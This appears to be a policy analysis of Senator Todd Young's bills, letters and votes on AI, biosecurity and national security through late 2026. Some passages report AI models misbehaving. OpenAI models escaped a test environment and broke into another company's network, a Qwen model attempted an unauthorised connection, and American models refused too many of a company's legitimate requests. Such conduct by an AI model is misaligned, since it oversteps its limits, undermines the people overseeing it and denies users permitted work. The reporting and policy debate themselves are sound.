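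Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still consider practical laboratory skill a significant barrier, though one that automation could lower. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, was cautiously optimistic in August 2026. She told Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### What the commission recommends on misuse

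The NSCEB wrote much less about misuse than about competition. It left biodefence in general to a separate group, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The NSCEB's section on the harms of biotechnology contains only one of its 49 recommendations, although several others, such as those on export controls and intelligence, are meant to stop hostile states from using biotechnology for military purposes.

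In that one broad recommendation, the commission says Congress should direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research. As one option, it suggests a new body, probably in the Commerce Department, to take over duties now spread across many agencies. The body would look for emerging risks, fund research on safety tools and collect reports of problems without assigning blame. It would also license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms and enforce the screening of DNA orders.

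When a customer orders a piece of DNA, the company screens the order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions or refuse the order. When the commission finished its research, American screening standards were voluntary, and the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance. The industry wanted a standard that the government could enforce.

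The commission recognised that lists of known hazards work less well for new or poorly understood risks. AI makes this worse, because a model can propose sequences that do not resemble any known pathogen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want companies to judge a DNA order by what the sequence would do as well as by what it resembles. They would also require controls on desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

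In arguing for a permanent expert body, the commission criticised governments and scientists for tending to respond to new technology with a sudden moratorium. It gave the example of AI, where many industry leaders called for a pause on large experiments after the release of ChatGPT, and the government took a year to create the AI Safety Institute. The commissioners thought this slow reaction had reduced confidence in the government's ability to oversee powerful technology. They wanted biology to have working safeguards before it reached the same point.

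Licensing and enforced screening are much stricter than anything in Young's AI testing bill, which relies on voluntary cooperation. He may see the two fields differently because biologists have decades of experience with dangerous organisms, and a DNA order is easier to check than the full range of what an AI model can do. He may also have accepted these measures as part of a text he supported as a whole.

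### Young's own words on competition and misuse

All eleven commissioners approved the report, which describes itself as their "unanimous consensus". It is closer to Young's own position than the Senate roadmap is, because he led the work for years and signed the opening letter. But like the roadmap, it is a compromise, and the commissioners do not always speak for one another. In the Hill article *America can’t afford to fall behind China in the race for biotech*, one commissioner promoted the report but noted that the views were "solely my own". Young's own statements are a better guide to which parts of the report matter most to him.

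Young's statements on AI and biology are mostly about competition. In a letter they signed in April 2025, he and Rozo warned that "China surges ahead" and that adversaries could use biotechnology to gain "battlefield advantage or geopolitical leverage". The letter does not mention terrorists or lone attackers. When he promoted a bill on biological data on 16 June 2026, Young called the data a "strategic national resource" and said the bill would protect it from "exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party". He was describing the risk that China will take American data, not the risk that someone will use it to make a pathogen.

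He has sometimes described the aim more broadly. On 12 March 2026 he said that innovation was about more than winning a race and also about "securing the safety and prosperity of our country" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Ensure American Leadership in AI and Biotech*, 2026). He did not say which dangers he meant. In September 2026 he warned of attacks that use AI, but his examples were hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

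Young was more direct in his 2023 interview with Roll Call than in any of these statements. In the interview, he described a malicious actor using AI and DNA synthesisers to create a deadly pathogen. The occasion explains part of the difference, since a senator announcing a research bill will naturally talk about research, and arguments about competition with China win votes from both parties. Young may be as worried about misuse as he was in 2023, but he now mentions it far less often than the race with China.

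### The bills that followed

The commission's four members in Congress have turned many of its ideas into bills, and each has sponsored at least one. Young and Bice introduced the broadest, the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, in 2025. It would require a national strategy and an office to coordinate the work of the health, energy, defence and science agencies. It would also support manufacturing in the United States and protect biotechnology facilities from foreign interference.

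Young's other bills deal with the supply of data for AI:

- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST write standards so that researchers can combine biological datasets and train models on them. Young introduced it in March 2026 with Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, while Khanna and Jay Obernolte led the House version.
- The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Energy Department build a single point of access to biological data, especially data that the government manages or pays for. Young introduced it in June 2026 with Padilla and Mike Rounds.
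- America's Living Library Act would have the Interior Department collect and sequence DNA from animals, plants, fungi and microbes on public land.
- The Cloud LAB Act would support laboratories that scientists can use remotely, which would produce large amounts of new data.

Four of the commission's recommendations also appeared in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Young's office matched each one to a bill. Three of the bills are Young's own, on standards, public lands and cloud labs. The fourth, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, deals most directly with misuse. It would require DNA companies to screen both orders and customers under rules from the Commerce Department. Its sponsors are Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but Young's office presented it as part of the same programme as his own bills.

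Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list the bills on biosecurity and AI before Congress in August 2026. By then no committee had voted on the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, America's Living Library Act or the Cotton and Klobuchar bill. Earlier bills on DNA screening lapsed with the previous Congress, and these three will lapse in January, as will Young's AI bills, if they have not passed by then.

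At least one of the commission's goals has advanced faster through the NDAA. Congress used it to restrict federal purchases from named Chinese biotechnology companies, much as the commission had recommended. The measure mainly serves the competition with China. Gary Peters and Bill Hagerty introduced the BIOSECURE Act, the Senate bill with the same aim. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to extend the restrictions to more Chinese sequencing equipment and biological AI.

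### Whether better data would also help attackers

Young's data bills rest on the idea that better data produce better models. If that is true, the data could also improve a model for someone who wants to cause harm. The developers of Evo 1, a model that learns from DNA, tried to prevent such misuse by leaving some virus data out of its training. But they had published the model openly, so other researchers could later train it on virus data, which made it significantly better at predicting dangerous traits. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of biological AI models have any safeguards. Once people have downloaded a dataset, no one can take it back. Guerra told Owens that open data and tools from universities and research institutes concern her more than those that companies keep private.

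Some of the commission's proposals would make data easier to obtain. In its plan for the NIST standards, AI-ready data would be available in raw form, and software could retrieve them within a year of collection. The commission also asks for access controls proportional to the data's sensitivity, and says that data on what a biological system does deserve special consideration. However, it defines "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or a group. This definition suits the aims of protecting patients and keeping American genomes away from China, but it would not cover data on what makes a virus more dangerous, because such data do not identify anyone.

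Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026), which draws on a summary from Young's staff, reports that a national laboratory would run a pilot with cybersecurity safeguards within two years and complete the system, with stronger security requirements, within five. Young said that the bill would preserve existing privacy protections. The safeguards listed do not include separate limits on data about dangerous pathogens. The Cloud LAB Act addresses misuse more directly. It calls for secure access controls and for identity checks that would make it harder for an attacker to use a remote laboratory anonymously.

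The objection is therefore a good reason to amend the data bills but a weaker reason to reject them. Most biological data, such as the genomes of crops, would be of little use to an attacker. Guerra favours building large datasets with tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists can use the riskiest parts. The National Institutes of Health already does something similar with a database of genetic and health information. Researchers need a committee's approval to use the more sensitive data, and they can work with the most sensitive data only on approved cloud systems, without downloading them.

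A central system could make such rules easier to apply. In 2019, biological data were spread over more than 1,700 databases with different access rules, and a single entry point would let the government set one policy. It would also make mistakes more harmful, because anyone could easily find a dangerous dataset that had been put in the wrong category. The outcome would depend largely on whether Congress told the Energy Department to sort data by the risk of misuse as well as by privacy.

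Sherwood-Randall and colleagues support central management of biological data, citing the commission's work in support, but do not think controls on data are enough. They also want compulsory DNA screening, which the commission favoured too, and compulsory tests of advanced AI models for biological risks before release, to standards that CAISI could set. Under Young's bill, such tests would remain voluntary.

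## Young's security bills, letters and votes on AI since 2025

Young's security bills and letters since 2025 deal with three dangers: foreign governments could steal American models, Chinese models could leak the data of Americans who use them, and attackers could use AI to break into computer networks. Senators discussing AI and national security may also have in mind the danger that AI systems could act outside their developers' control, which Young's bills and letters barely address.

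### The cyber letter of March 2025

On 12 March 2025 Young and eleven other Republican senators asked President Trump to build up the country's offensive cyber capabilities, the ability to break into an adversary's networks to spy on them or shut them down. Their letter, published in full in *Young, Colleagues Lead Letter Supporting Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (Sen. Todd Young's office, 2025), lists Chinese intrusions into the Treasury, Commerce and State Departments, and into telecommunications companies, where hackers could locate millions of Americans and record their calls. The senators argued that the Biden administration had let China do this "with near impunity", and that only visible consequences would deter it.

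The 2025 letter does not mention AI, but it is relevant because the senators also warned that Chinese hackers had already placed themselves inside critical infrastructure, ready to disrupt it in a crisis. Young returned to infrastructure eighteen months later in a letter that concerned AI. The 2025 letter is weak evidence of his own thinking, because twelve members of one party signed it and much of it blamed the previous president.

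### The vote on state AI laws

That summer the Republican budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Under it, a state that enforced its AI laws would have risked losing federal funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Particle News' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* lists Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote against the amendment, so Young voted for it.

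The vote is weaker evidence of Young's views than the 99-1 margin suggests. Cruz, who had been negotiating to save the moratorium, also voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators could join the majority without deciding whether federal law should ever override state law. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on a national framework. A senator could consistently oppose a ban that put nothing in place of the state laws and support one that came with federal rules.

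Supporters of the idea, including Trump, tried again to pass it in the defence bill that December, but MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out of the final text. Senators therefore did not have to vote on it separately, and Young's position on overriding state law remains unclear. The House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would be a better test of his position because it pairs a suspension of state laws with federal rules.

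### The DeepSeek letter

Most of Young's work on the Intelligence Committee in 2025 concerned biotechnology. In *Young Applauds Committee Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), his office listed eight provisions he had worked to secure in the annual bill the committee approved that July. Six were about biotechnology and one was about the COVID-19 pandemic. The eighth called for a strategy on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies in general.

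Young's main letter on AI that year was about Chinese models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model in January 2025, and American officials later alleged that the company was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Young, Ted Budd and five other Republicans asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate. Giant FM reports that they also asked the department to look for hidden access points, or "backdoors", in Chinese open-source models generally, and to brief Congress on its findings. They asked how CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would work on cybersecurity and data protection.

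The letter treats two ways data could leak as one. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends every question to the company's servers, so China could obtain the data even if the app had no hidden flaw. If a business downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, a leak would require something less obvious, such as an AI agent opening a connection its user did not ask for. The evidence for this second route is still limited. In November 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter from Cantwell and Mike Rounds describing a test by researchers at Cohere, an AI company, in which a Chinese Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The senators added that this did not establish deliberate malicious behaviour.

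Young and his colleagues compared the problem to Huawei, whose equipment Congress had paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. They asked only for an investigation, though the comparison suggests a ban.

In the same letter, the senators asked the department to review how AI models might be circumventing export controls on semiconductors. This implies they wanted the controls to work, but it doesn't show which chips Young thinks American companies should be free to sell to China, or how strict the licensing should be.

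### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Young's only bill devoted to AI security, S. 3202, deals with theft. He introduced it on 19 November 2025 with one cosponsor, Mark Kelly of Arizona, a fellow member of the Intelligence Committee. In his office's release, *Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Young said that foreign adversaries "race to steal and exploit cutting-edge AI systems". The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

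Young's release promised an "AI security playbook" from the NSA. The phrase doesn't appear in the bill. The U.S. Congress's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) calls for "security guidance", which the NSA's AI Security Center would write and distribute. The guidance would have to cover:

- weaknesses peculiar to AI systems, as opposed to ordinary software;
- the parts of the AI supply chain, from training data to computing facilities, that would help an attacker most;
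- ways to protect weights, control access to networks, vet employees and counter espionage;
- how to detect a theft or an act of sabotage, respond to it and recover.

The general advice would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, and the NSA would prepare secret briefings for service providers. The bill covers only AI that the NSA's director judges would be a grave threat in the wrong hands. Its examples include systems that match human experts in biological or nuclear matters, cyber offence, persuasion or AI research. The definition of theft includes "exploitation of public interfaces", so it might cover a competitor who copies a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions.

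The bill imposes duties only on the NSA. The director would have to interview experts, study companies' published safety policies and visit the places where they develop AI, then report to the intelligence committees after 180 days and again within a year. But the bill gives the agency no right to enter buildings or demand documents. If the guidance recommended vetting everyone with access to a company's model weights, the company could decide that vetting was too slow and expensive and face no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026) expresses surprise that the sponsors did not use the word "voluntary" and predicts broad support once they clarify the point. It also notes that the bill authorizes no new money.

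The playbook comes from the House companion bill of June 2025, which AGORA reproduces as *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). That bill would also require the NSA to say what level of security, if any, would call for the government to take a substantial part in developing or overseeing advanced AI, and to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a highly secure government facility. Young and Sen. Mark Kelly's version includes neither task, perhaps because they thought the idea unwise or expected it to lose them votes. It is also unclear how much of their bill began with Young, because Kelly's office traced it to Kelly's own AI plan in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

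Much of what S. 3202 proposed became law within a month through the defence bill of 18 December 2025, which ordered the NSA to develop guidance against the theft of AI by hostile states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) shows that the two measures overlap on vulnerabilities, sensitive parts of the supply chain, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. The House had been working on the same idea before Young introduced his bill, so the provision is poor evidence of his influence.

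S. 3202 would still add deadlines, a request for a public version of the final report, and a requirement that the NSA consult developers, which the new law only permits. It specifically mentions model weights and insider threats. It covers states and "other highly resourced actors", which could include a large criminal group. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), still listed the bill in committee at the start of September 2026.

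On 20 May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 by 14 votes to 3, with Young in favour. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI center would share intelligence about threats with frontier developers. The center would also offer researchers a testbed for security work, including tests of models before release. Another section would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed exports of advanced chips or model weights.

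The export provision is stricter than anything in the DeepSeek letter, but Sen. Bennet's office (2026) attributed it to Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat. Young's vote shows that he was willing to accept it in a bill that also covered intelligence budgets, Ukraine and Israel.

### The letter to Marco Rubio

Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 24 September 2026. He wanted the National Security Council to hold formal talks with AI companies and cybersecurity specialists to improve understanding of AI's threats to national security. According to Gold, who saw the letter, Young warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure.

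Young probably asked Rubio about the security of hospitals, which a secretary of state does not usually handle, because Trump had also made him acting national security adviser in May 2025. The holder of that post runs the National Security Council's staff, and the council can bring together agencies that otherwise work on AI separately, including the NSA and the Commerce Department.

The request followed two events that summer. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. In July, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being told to, according to a letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026). The July incident bears on Young's warning, since models that can break into one network by themselves could help an attacker break into a hospital's.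 It was also a failure of control, which needs different remedies. Better defences at the hospital would help with both problems, but they would not explain why the models attacked.

Young asked for talks in which AI developers could describe the risks as they saw them without taking on any new obligation. Semafor's headline on Gold's article described a Republican pressing for "more AI oversight", which is too strong if oversight means checking what companies do and being able to correct it. The word fits better in a looser sense, because Young wanted the White House to pay closer attention, and officials can hardly supervise a technology they don't understand. His request also resembles the intelligence bill he had voted for in May. In its report on that bill, the committee said it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms. Young wanted a similar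 conversation at a higher level. It is unclear whether Rubio arranged it.

Other senators had already asked for more than Young. In May, Jim Banks, his Republican colleague from Indiana, wrote to Rubio and four other senior officials, prompted by the advanced cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In the text his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight to Address Emerging National Security* (2026), Banks asks when companies should be "expected or mandated" to report security information or hand over their models. He also asked what would happen if a company declined to cooperate for financial or political reasons. Every voluntary scheme, including Young's, has this weakness. Banks shared Young's concern with beating China, but it led him to ask tougher questions.

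Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration in August. Much of their complaint was about the government's own conduct. They thought the sudden action against Anthropic had been opaque and would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the company that OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests. The senators asked nine questions about the administration's standards, legal powers and appeals process, and called for a framework set out in law. Kelly, the cosponsor of Young's NSA bill, was one of the five.

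Both of those letters also address loss of control. Banks wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and the Democrats mentioned risks from "misalignment in the models themselves". Young does not raise this concern in his statements on DeepSeek or S. 3202. S. 3202 lists autonomy and self-improvement among the abilities that make a model dangerous, but only to identify models worth protecting from thieves. In his office's announcement of the CREATE AI Act, an outside supporter raised loss of control, but Young did not. This doesn't prove that he dismisses the danger, and he may have discussed it elsewhere.

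### The October task force

In October 2026 Trump announced a task force on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. This made Clayton a more obvious person for senators to write to than Rubio, and two of Young's regular partners, Cantwell and Rounds, wrote to him. They urged the administration to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape a test environment (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

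They wrote again on 17 November. AI had just uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts and could not tell whether the customers had sent them. The two senators asked Clayton to convene developers, security companies and infrastructure operators, much as Young had asked Rubio to do, but they also gave the participants the task of getting AI tools that find and repair software flaws into banks, hospitals and utilities. Young signed neither letter, and his view of the task force is unclear.

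### The Senate from January 2027

Young has written nearly all his AI bills with a Democrat, so the change of majority on 3 January 2027 will hurt him less than it might hurt other Republicans. He could reintroduce S. 3202, or Kelly could take over as lead sponsor. A separate bill may also no longer seem worthwhile, since so much of S. 3202 is already law. The Intelligence Committee would still be a natural place for the bill unless Democrats reorganise the work. The Associated Press reported in November that one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, which could draw bills away from the two committees where Young has worked on most of his.

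The harder question for Young is what Democrats will ask of their Republican partners. Democrats will need some Republican votes to reach 60, as well as Trump's signature. Cantwell now wants enforceable standards, and Kelly has called for a process set in law to evaluate frontier models. Young could use his position to keep testing voluntary, or accept compulsory testing in exchange for something he wants, such as research funding.

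A floor vote on mandatory testing would reveal more about Young than anything he has signed since 2025, because he would have to take a position on that single question. In a letter, he can raise a danger without choosing a remedy, and so far he has voted either on large packages or with almost every other senator.
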